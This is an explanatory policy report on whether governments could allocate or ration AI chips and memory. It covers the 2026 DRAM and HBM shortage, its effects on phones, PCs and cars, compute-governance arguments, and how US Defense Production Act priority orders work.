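# Allocating or rationing AI hardware by public rules: feasibility and cost

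## AI chips, memory and who decides who gets them

Under an allocation rule, a government decides who may obtain scarce hardware, how much of it, or in what order. Rationing is a stricter form that limits the quantity for each buyer or use. Governments already apply such rules to some artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. The United States requires a permit, called an export licence, to send its most advanced AI processors to foreign buyers. It can also require a manufacturer to fill government orders first, and it gives researchers time on publicly funded computers. Outside these cases, hardware makers choose their own customers. Proposals in 2026 would give governments more of that choice, either to protect buyers of phones, cars and other electronics from a shortage or to slow the development of AI.

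People in the field use "compute" to mean both the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means using access to compute, or information about it, to carry out public policy on AI.

### From a silicon disc to a data centre

A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts them apart. The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known ones, such as Nvidia's H200, are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games. DRAM is the short-term memory in phones, computers, cars and servers, which holds whatever the processor is working on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but manufacturers stack it in layers and place the stack right beside the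 AI chip, because ordinary memory would supply data too slowly and leave the chip idle. Phone memory and AI server memory therefore compete for the same production capacity, even though phones and AI servers use very different processors.

One AI server, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet of linked processors that began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia designs it, and other companies manufacture it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, though that figure is a few years old and excludes the chips that some cloud companies design for themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the processors, as it does the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

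The memory comes from different companies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron account for more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The HBM market is split even more unevenly. TechSpot, citing figures from the research firm TrendForce in late 2025, gave SK Hynix over half of it, Samsung just over a quarter, and Micron much of the rest.

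Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component. TSMC does this with its CoWoS process, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was also expanding packaging capacity with Amkor and SPIL. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics supply the substrates, the small boards on which the packaged chips sit, and Foxconn and other firms build the finished servers. These go into data centres owned by hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or by "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Most AI developers rent capacity in these data centres and own few of the chips they use.

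### Sellers already ration

A shortage at any one of these steps limits the whole chain, and in 2026 several have shortages at once. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year, called the forecast "supply-constrained", and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the gap between customer demand and what the industry can produce for Nvidia at roughly $100 billion for the year.

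Prices have risen, which reduces demand, but suppliers allocate much of their output earlier, through contracts. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its capacity for HBM, DRAM and NAND (the flash memory that stores files) had "virtually" sold out through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). By the end of April 2026, Samsung's HBM capacity for the year was also fully booked, and Seok reported in the Korean outlet Digital Today that worried customers were already placing orders for 2027. A buyer without a contract in mid-2026 was therefore late, whatever price it offered.

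The contracts have also grown longer. Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026) describes agreements with more than ten customers, typically for five years, with commitments to buy set volumes and deposits to secure those commitments. It is unclear how much of the company's output they tie up, since its executives declined to give the share of sales, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. TrendForce, relaying Korean press reports, put long-term agreements at about 40% of Samsung's contracts and rising. If that is right, most of Samsung's contracts still come up for renewal fairly often, and a government could redirect that output without breaking a multi-year agreement, though it will have less room to do so as more long contracts are signed.

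A single buyer can seek a large share of the world's memory chips. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers per month, around 40% of world output. That figure is a maximum, and TechSpot described the deals with Samsung and SK Hynix as preliminary.

Nvidia sits in the middle of the supply chain and rations in both directions. It reserves its suppliers' capacity years ahead. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports $95.2 billion in supply-related commitments in January 2026, and GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* gives $279 billion for supply and capacity two quarters later. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes reservations at nearly every stage of production through 2028. Some of this money pays for factories that would otherwise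 not exist. Kinsus, for instance, plans to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. But reservations also keep other buyers out, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors.

Nvidia decides which customers receive its chips, and when. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes chief executive Jensen Huang closely watching how the company divided chips among its cloud customers. Some buyers secure chips in advance. On the August call, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia also said it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and would provide credit support for some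 of their data centres, so it influences which developers can afford its products as well as which receive them.

Nvidia has even set something like a quota. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese requirement. An earlier Tom's Hardware story, *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, relayed a claim that Nvidia had told cloud providers to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Both are press reports, and the terms behind them are private. Unlike under a public rule, a rejected buyer has no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal.

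AI hardware is already allocated privately rather than sold on an open market, so defenders of the current system cannot say that it simply goes to whoever values it most. A public rule would replace or override that allocation, which buyers have relied on to pay deposits and companies have relied on to start building factories. A government that reorders the queue would therefore take places from buyers who have paid for them.

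### The case that compute can be governed

Sastry and colleagues make the standard argument that governments could allocate or ration AI hardware. They start by comparing the ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy published data or algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that come from very few places. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern and qualify each one.

Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, uses more than 25 megawatts. Newer sites are much easier to spot. The first phase of the Ohio campus that Nvidia has secured for OpenAI should support 4.25 gigawatts, about 170 times as much. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal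 what runs inside it.

Whoever holds an AI chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing capacity at the same moment. But determined buyers would probably look for ways around a ban, such as smuggling chips, buying chips just below the legal limit or renting access through the cloud.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and checking their speed, memory and connections. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability every year, and some specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-4, so a threshold set for general models would miss a dangerous specialised model that used as little.

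Finally, the compute supply chain is concentrated, so a government that can influence a handful of firms can influence nearly all production. The paper warns that this could change, and that controls may contribute to the change because a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use these properties. Visibility means knowing who is building and running large AI systems, for example by requiring cloud companies to report their biggest customers. But the collected information could expose private or commercial secrets and would attract spies. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of NAIRR, a US pilot programme that provides researchers with public computing resources.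 Enforcement means using compute to make actors follow rules, either by cutting off violators or by building limits into the chips. The authors call built-in limits "highly speculative" and present them as a direction for research.

They call allocation "a blunt tool" because it requires officials to know in advance which projects will turn out well. A yearly limit on the production of AI chips would probably raise prices, hurt the buyers who already struggle to pay and discourage investment in new factories. On its own, it would not let the government choose who gets the chips. A public reserve that bought up chips and released them gradually would give officials more control, but it would require spending heavily on hardware that loses value as newer chips appear, and it would put a great deal of power in few hands.

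*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, surveys possibilities, and its nineteen authors did not all endorse every idea in it. Several worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and call readers' suspicion "healthy".

A larger limitation is that the argument concerns AI chips and applies only partly to memory. It extends easily to HBM, which sits in the same package as the AI chip and goes wherever the chip goes. Ordinary DRAM has a concentrated supply chain and is easy to count at the factory, but it then goes into phones, cars and servers, and no one can tell from a memory chip's design which of these it will serve. A rule for DRAM would probably have to apply to the three manufacturers, since policing their many customers looks unworkable.

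Memory also makes it harder to apply the main safeguard that Sastry and colleagues propose, which is to leave consumer and non-AI hardware alone. This is quite feasible for processors, since they estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. But a rule that divides DRAM between data centres and phone makers necessarily affects consumer hardware.

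### Two aims and four kinds of rule

People want public allocation for two different reasons. The first is to protect other buyers from the shortage. CSIS reports that in June 2026, US trade associations representing groups including telecommunications providers, carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers urged the Trump administration to act on the memory shortage. The second is to control who can build powerful AI, and how fast, for safety or national security.

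These aims can conflict. New memory factories would satisfy the carmakers, but they would also let AI developers build more. A government that gave its own AI project priority for memory would gain control over AI but leave less memory for everyone else. Over time, the case for protecting other buyers weakens as supply catches up, while worries about powerful AI would probably grow as chips became plentiful.

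Four kinds of rule follow from them:

- A priority-rated order is one that a producer must by law fill before its other orders. It changes who waits and leaves total output alone.
- A quota sets a maximum or minimum share for a country, a group of buyers or a use. Governments can attach one to export licences, or require memory makers to keep part of their output for consumer goods.
- Public supply means that the government buys, builds or subsidises hardware and decides who may use it.
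- A cap limits the total, such as the number of AI chips produced in a year or the amount of compute that one developer may assemble.

Priority orders and reserved shares are suited to protecting other buyers. Caps are meant almost entirely to control powerful AI. Public supply and export quotas can serve several purposes, so it is harder to judge whether they have worked.

Enforcing any of these rules requires legal power over the producer and the ability to check compliance. Nvidia and Micron are American, but TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, so no government can command the whole supply chain by itself. Checking compliance is much easier for a few factories than for thousands of buyers, and easier for a chip in a known data centre than for one that has passed through several countries.

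The last test is cost, which includes the risk of reduced investment as well as higher prices. SK Hynix told investors in July 2026 that it was basing its expansion plans on demand secured by long-term contracts. CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build. If a public rule makes those contracts less dependable, manufacturers may add less capacity, which could prolong the shortage the rule was meant to relieve.

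## How AI data centres and consumer devices compete for memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM and ordinary DRAM with much the same machines, in the same cleanrooms (dust-free chipmaking halls). Unless they can expand, every wafer they use for HBM leaves one fewer for other buyers.

### What a gigabyte of HBM displaces

A manufacturer generally commits its HBM first because HBM buyers sign contracts early. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM by December 2025, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Planners calculate how many wafers the promised HBM will need, then divide the rest among memory for servers, PCs, phones, graphics cards and cars. They cannot correct a mistake quickly because a wafer spends months in the factory, and HBM must then be stacked and tested.

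HBM takes more wafer capacity per gigabyte than DDR5, the standard DRAM in new PCs and servers. Micron has put the "trade ratio" at 3 to 1, meaning that the wafer capacity used to make one gigabyte of HBM could make three gigabytes of DDR5. The ratio rises with each generation of HBM, and by June 2026 Micron was describing it as more than three (S&P Global, 2026).

Part of the reason is layout. The chips in a stack communicate through thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon, and each chip needs a much wider data connection than a laptop chip has. Both take up area that stores no data. The rest is mostly waste. One common HBM product stacks twelve memory chips, and a fault in one chip or one joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer went in successfully 99% of the time, only about 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The two effects multiply. Suppose that HBM needed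 twice the area per gigabyte and that a third of that area went to waste: the ratio would be 2 ÷ ⅔, which is three. (These are round numbers to show the arithmetic, not Micron's own.)

Moving wafers to HBM therefore reduces the world's total supply of memory. If a factory gets one unit of DDR5 from each of 100 wafers and then moves 15 of those wafers to HBM, it makes 85 units of DDR5 and 5 of HBM. Its total output falls by a tenth even though every machine is still running.

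The same ratio gives the number of laptops that could be equipped with memory instead of one AI chip. Nvidia's B300, from the generation before Vera Rubin, carries 288 GB of HBM. The wafers used to make that memory could have produced 3 × 288 = 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. A cabinet of 72 B300s is equivalent to almost 3,900 laptops, and a single older H200, with 141 GB, to about 26. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* projects that a single Nvidia processor could hold 384 GB by 2027, equivalent to 72 laptops at the same ratio, or more if it keeps rising.

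This example leaves out the ordinary DRAM elsewhere in an AI server, so it understates how much memory the server uses. It also does not show that 54 more laptops would be made if Nvidia sold one fewer chip, because the memory manufacturer might well use the freed wafers for server memory.

### Prices and output

Large buyers negotiate contract prices, usually every quarter, and buyers who need chips immediately pay the spot price. Contract buyers paid $8.70 for a common 16-gigabit (2 GB) DDR5 chip in October 2025. By the following September they were paying $48, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). The figures come from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products. A 16 GB laptop needs eight of these chips, so the contract price of its memory rose from about $70 to $384 in under a year.

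Memory prices rose fastest in the first half of 2026. Borecraft's *J.P. Morgan Report for Global Memory (DRAM, NAND)*, a blog summary, cites TrendForce's figure of a 90–95% rise in the first quarter. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* reported TrendForce's forecast that conventional DRAM would rise another 58–63% in the second quarter. Two such increases would triple a price.

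The increases have since slowed. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce attributes the slowdown to long-term agreements that now cap prices on nearly half the volume customers buy, and to PC and phone makers' limited ability to absorb further increases. For 2027, it expects prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

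Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, measured in bits, but said this would still fall well short of demand. Most of buyers' extra spending therefore goes on higher prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% in three months, Evertiq reported. Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 39% in the quarter it reported in June 2025 to 87% in the quarter it reported in September 2026. Economists call this kind of profit a scarcity rent, the extra earned by holding a good whose supply cannot grow quickly.

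*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, which seems to contradict the growth in output. TrendForce, by contrast, expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if Han's sources mean the supply left for smaller buyers, though that is a guess. It would fit the experience of Team Group, whose chief executive, Gerry Chen, said that the company cannot get enough volume under its contracts and has to buy the rest on the spot market at 30–50% above contract prices. So a contract gives a buyer higher priority, but a small buyer may still not get enough memory.

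### Why manufacturers still favour data centres

Higher profit margins probably explain why manufacturers favoured AI data centres over consumer devices when the shortage began, but that explanation no longer fits Micron's latest quarterly results. IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), reporting on work by the research firm Counterpoint, gives the usual account, in which manufacturers put higher-margin AI and server products ahead of phones. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* found that the company's phone and PC unit had an operating margin of 88% in the quarter, against 76% for cloud memory, yet it was the only unit to ship less memory than before.

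Revenue per wafer supports the same conclusion. At $48 for a 16-gigabit chip, DDR5 sells for $3 per gigabit. EconoTimes gives TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. But the wafer capacity for one gigabit of HBM could make three gigabits of DDR5, worth $9. Even if big customers paid only $30 for the DDR5 chip, it would bring in slightly more per wafer than HBM4 at the top of its range. In October 2025, when the chip sold for $8.70, those three gigabits would have brought in only $1.63, far less than one gigabit of HBM at the 2027 prices.

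Micron has acknowledged that HBM earns a lower margin than ordinary DRAM. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September 2026 that higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call.

Manufacturers probably keep making HBM because they do not expect today's DDR5 price to last, whereas HBM customers sign contracts for years ahead. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the HBM market would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028. A supplier that drops out for a year may also lose its place in the next generation of AI chips. If this is right, a government that moved some wafers back to ordinary DRAM would cost manufacturers less in the short run than the standard account implies, and their main loss would be in long-term business.

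The competition now extends beyond HBM to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce attributes the third-quarter price rises mainly to North American cloud companies, which signed long-term agreements and then ordered more RDIMMs, the server modules of ordinary DRAM. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, links this demand to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and need many general-purpose servers as well as AI chips. Laptops and servers can use DDR5 from the same wafer, without HBM's 3-to-1 penalty. A rule that limited only HBM would not restrict server demand for DDR5, and cloud companies could buy the DDR5 that the rule freed.

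The shift affects each kind of device differently. In 2026 manufacturers delivered the agreed quantities to PC makers, but 蘇 reports that PC supply may shrink in 2027 as more capacity moves to servers. Phone makers' allotments are already tight. Suppliers are phasing out GDDR6, an older graphics memory, while AI chips use much of the supply of its successor. Televisions and network equipment depend heavily on smaller Taiwanese manufacturers, which have profited greatly from the gap in supply. Evertiq reports that DRAM revenue at one of them, Nanya, rose by 59.9% in the third quarter.

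Before the worst of the shortage, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it was ending sales of two older types of memory, DDR4 and LPDDR4, to high-volume customers in phones, PCs, data centres and consumer goods. It kept supplying carmakers and industrial, defence and networking customers, which use small volumes for many years. Micron was, in effect, rationing by type of use, and a public rule could do the same.

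### How much memory data centres take

Estimates of data centres' share of memory in 2026 range from 50% to 70%, and neither figure is very solid. The upper one seems to come from the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* cites recent reporting, chiefly a Journal article, that data centres would use "up to" 70% of the year's memory. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* gives "roughly 70 percent", while CSIS's other analysis attributes a range of 50–70% to "some estimates". None of them specifies whether the figure covers DRAM alone or flash storage too, or whether it counts wafers, gigabytes or money.

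HBM's share of memory production depends heavily on whether it is measured in wafers or gigabytes. In the imaginary factory above, HBM is 15% of the wafers but under 6% of the gigabytes. A government that reserved "half of all memory" for consumer goods would have to specify the unit.

Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity, according to a separate December forecast by the market research firm IDC, as described by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The committed share may be higher still for 2027, since Micron says customers have already committed to more than 75% of its output for that year.

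TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) gives a much lower estimate. It relays a Taiwanese newspaper's projection that AI would take nearly 20% of DRAM supply, with HBM and fast graphics memory converted into equivalent wafers. The projection appears to include the memory that AI systems use directly but omit most of the ordinary DRAM in data-centre servers.

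OpenAI's reported wafer agreements for its Stargate data-centre project are hard to reconcile with that projection, because their maximum of around 40% of world output is double the share that the newspaper gave to all of AI. Most likely, the agreements set a ceiling for later years and are a poor guide to deliveries in 2026. On this evidence, data centres as a whole probably take at least half of the world's memory, and AI chips themselves much less.

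The memory shortage is expensive for AI developers too, but they can outbid phone makers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while that spending grows by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These figures imply that the companies' spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of 70% revenue growth unless TrendForce counts the HBM inside AI chips as memory.

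### Phones, laptops, consoles and cars

The effects are clearest in phones. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that shipments fell by a record 22% to 255.3 million in July to September. Counterpoint estimated a slightly smaller fall, but still the weakest third quarter since 2012, according to *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). Both are preliminary estimates of actual shipments, while the annual figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

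Phone makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the total. IDC now expects shipments in this price range to fall to 180 million in 2027, or 19% of the total, compared with its earlier forecast of 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

| Devices | Shipments | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
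| Phones, third quarter of 2026 | down 22% on a year earlier | measured, preliminary | IDC |
| Phones, third quarter of 2026 | down 20% on a year earlier | measured, preliminary | Counterpoint, via Rojas |
| Phones, 2026 | down 14%, to about 1.09 billion | forecast | IDC, via Gangwar |
| Phones, 2027 | down 12.6%, to 953 million | forecast | IDC, via Gangwar |
| Phones, 2027 | down 6% | forecast | Counterpoint, via IANS |
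| PCs, 2026 | down 13.9%, to 255 million | forecast | IDC, via Gangwar |
| PCs, 2027 | down 11.2%, to 227 million | forecast | IDC, via Gangwar |

Cheap phones are affected most because memory costs about the same per gigabyte in any phone. Phones use a separate low-power memory with its own price, but at the DDR5 price, 4 GB would cost $96. A manufacturer could add that to the price of a $1,000 phone and lose some customers, but it could hardly make a $150 phone with $96 of memory. Counterpoint reports that manufacturers have raised prices, reduced the memory in their phones, withdrawn low-margin models and concentrated on fewer products. IDC expects Android phones to account for roughly 90% of the fall in shipments between 2026 and 2027, while shipments of Apple's phones fall by just 2.8%.

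IDC forecasts that the average price of a phone will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. These figures overstate the increase for any particular phone, because the average also rises when cheap models disappear. IDC's expectation that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30% is a better guide to like-for-like increases. The average also doesn't capture the effect on buyers who can no longer find a new phone for $150.

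Forecasts of phone sales have changed a lot. Early in 2026, IDC expected sales to fall by 5% that year. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a much larger fall, and by December IDC expected 14%. With eleven months gone, the 2026 figure should now be close to right. The 2027 forecasts are less certain, and the decline IDC expects is about twice Counterpoint's.

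Device makers have raised prices or planned to. CSIS reports that Dell expected to charge 15–20% more for PCs heading into 2026 and that Lenovo planned increases on laptops. Apple raised prices in June, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, explained that shielding customers had become "unsustainable". Apple later added $100 to the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models. Even so, the retailer Best Buy said that customers were still buying the laptops they needed.

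Some cheap laptops were still on sale in December 2026, including 16 GB machines for under $500. No maker could sell them at that price for long with memory at $384 per machine. Presumably the makers bought the memory earlier or under cheaper contracts, and 蘇 notes that PC makers were replacing their stocks with more expensive parts in the fourth quarter. IDC therefore told shoppers that this holiday season might be their last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price.

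There is less evidence on other products. CSIS lists game consoles among the goods that need the scarce memory. It also names Microsoft, which makes the Xbox, among companies that have blamed DRAM for higher consumer prices, but it doesn't say which products became more expensive. Ericsson has reported higher costs for its mobile base stations.

The shortage is especially hard on carmakers, who cannot switch suppliers quickly because they must test and approve each part over a long period. The operating margin of Micron's automotive and embedded unit rose from 20% to 79% in a year, which shows they are paying more. But the unit did not ship less memory, so for cars the shortage so far looks more like a price problem than a halt in supply.

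### Why new supply takes years

Manufacturers can increase output a little by moving to newer production methods that fit more bits on each wafer. Micron was relying on this for most of its growth in 2026. But each new method adds less than the one before, Micron explained on a mid-2026 call reposted by Moomoo, so larger increases require new cleanrooms. Micron said the obstacles to building them include long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits, and the need for more electricity. Some manufacturers have converted flash storage cleanrooms to DRAM, which is quicker than building new ones but makes storage scarcer.

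Micron expects a new factory in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory to be operating by the end of 2028, and supply from New York to begin only in 2030 or later. Full production comes after the first wafers, because customers must test the new chips before they accept them.

Money is no longer the main obstacle to making more memory chips. Micron planned capital spending of about $14 billion in fiscal 2025 and $20 billion in fiscal 2026, and now expects about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. Most of the increase will go on buildings. Spending at the end of 2026, however large, will add few chips in 2027.

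Manufacturers could have started earlier, but they had reasons to be cautious. A memory factory costs about the same to own whether or not its chips sell, so when several companies expand together and demand then weakens, prices collapse. Herbst recounts a warning from Willy Shih of Harvard Business School that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrives. There was also little sign of a boom in mid-2025. Micron's average DRAM prices had just fallen by a few percent, largely because it was selling more consumer memory, and it was cutting its wafer capacity for flash storage by 10%. Even in December 2025, when demand far exceeded supply, Micron promised investors it would stay "disciplined" about spending.

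Long contracts have eased this fear. By September 2026 Micron had signed 26 agreements worth about $150 billion, some running to 2031. Customers must pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it, and they had backed the agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, said the agreements gave the company enough certainty to build.

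Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end, partly because they are predicting different things. Counterpoint expects memory prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, but stabilising at five times the old level would give phone makers little relief. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, with new capacity going to AI and servers first. Team Group's Chen does not expect supply to match demand before then, and Intel's chief executive also saw no relief until 2028. SK Hynix says the shortage will last until 2030. Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and sees no point at which supply catches up. Counterpoint forecasts that phone shipments will grow 6% in 2028, which would still leave them at 86% of their 2025 level, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

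SK Hynix and Micron give the latest dates. They know their own building plans best, but they were also selling multi-year contracts, which customers are more likely to sign if they fear a shortage until 2030. Shih, who has no memory to sell, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Forecasts have also been too low so far. TrendForce raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion between two reports that year, according to its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026). If Shih is right, a rule to protect consumers that took a year to write, and then applied to wafers that take months to process, would start to help at about the same time as the new factories.

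## Laws that make chipmakers serve some buyers first

The United States and the European Union already have laws that can require chipmakers to fill some buyers' orders first, so neither would have to spend a year writing one. But legislators designed both laws for emergencies in defence and essential services, and they are poorly suited to a shortage of memory for phones and laptops.

### How one rated order works

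The US law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other work. Title III pays for extra production through loans, purchases and subsidies. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, found no complete record of how often agencies have used these powers, but its examples range from aluminium in the 1950s to baby formula.

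A 2012 executive order delegates the president's authority over such orders to the Commerce Department for most industrial goods, including chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, administers the rules, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commerce lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies put ratings on their own contracts.

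Suppose the Defense Department needs servers for a command centre. It signs a contract with a server maker and marks the contract with a firm delivery date and one of two priority ratings. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. DX ratings are rare and need approval at the top of the department. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved one for the armoured vehicles that protected US troops in Iraq from roadside bombs, which put their builders first in line for steel.

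The server maker needs DRAM to finish the job, so it must pass the rating on when it orders memory from Micron. Micron then has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or 10 for a DX order. It generally has to accept an order for a product it normally sells, even if it has already promised the same chips to an unrated customer. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more than it would charge a comparable commercial buyer.

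Micron has to delay other customers only as much as needed to deliver a rated order on time. When two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. A rating cannot shorten the months that a wafer spends in the factory, so Micron would have to fill an urgent order with finished chips or half-finished wafers meant for other customers.

The rules let Micron decide which customers lose chips. If every chip it makes this month already has a buyer and the rated order needs 5% of them, Micron could cut every customer by 5% or take the whole amount from one. It would probably spare the cloud companies that have paid deposits on five-year agreements and cut smaller buyers instead. A priority order for the military could therefore do the most harm to the phone and PC makers that the shortage has already hurt.

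Those customers could not recover their losses from Micron. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for any failure to deliver that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a memory maker, but executives could also face up to a year in prison.

### What the Act cannot do

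A rated order must promote "national defense", a term that Congress has widened many times. It now covers energy, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. This breadth has let presidents use the Act for projects with little connection to the armed forces. In 1974, Richard Nixon gave the builders of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline priority for materials, and in 2001 the government used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California during the state's energy crisis.

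A phone network or a hospital could probably qualify on similar grounds, but the case for a $150 phone is much weaker. An AI data centre that serves the military fits the definition better than any of these, so a president could use Title I to give AI developers priority for memory. The Act could worsen the consumer shortage at least as easily as relieve it.

The Act sets stricter conditions for managing a whole market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes two findings that the president must make: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings for control of a material's general distribution, although the briefing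 presents them as conditions on Title I generally. The president would therefore need to make them before dividing DRAM between phone makers and data centres, but not before prioritising a single contract for servers.

DRAM is plainly scarce, and weapons and military computers need it. The finding about hardship is harder to make, because the hardship has to come from meeting defence needs, and today it comes from commercial data centres. A president could argue that AI data centres are themselves a defence need, but that would be an odd basis for an order taking memory away from them.

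The president also cannot use the Act to control prices unless Congress first authorises controls by joint resolution. The Act's original Title IV allowed price ceilings, but Congress let that title expire in 1953. Section 104, which contains the current restriction, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A carmaker with a rated order would therefore get its memory sooner but still pay the market price. Since carmakers' main problem so far has been cost, a rating would help them only if the shortage began to stop their assembly lines.

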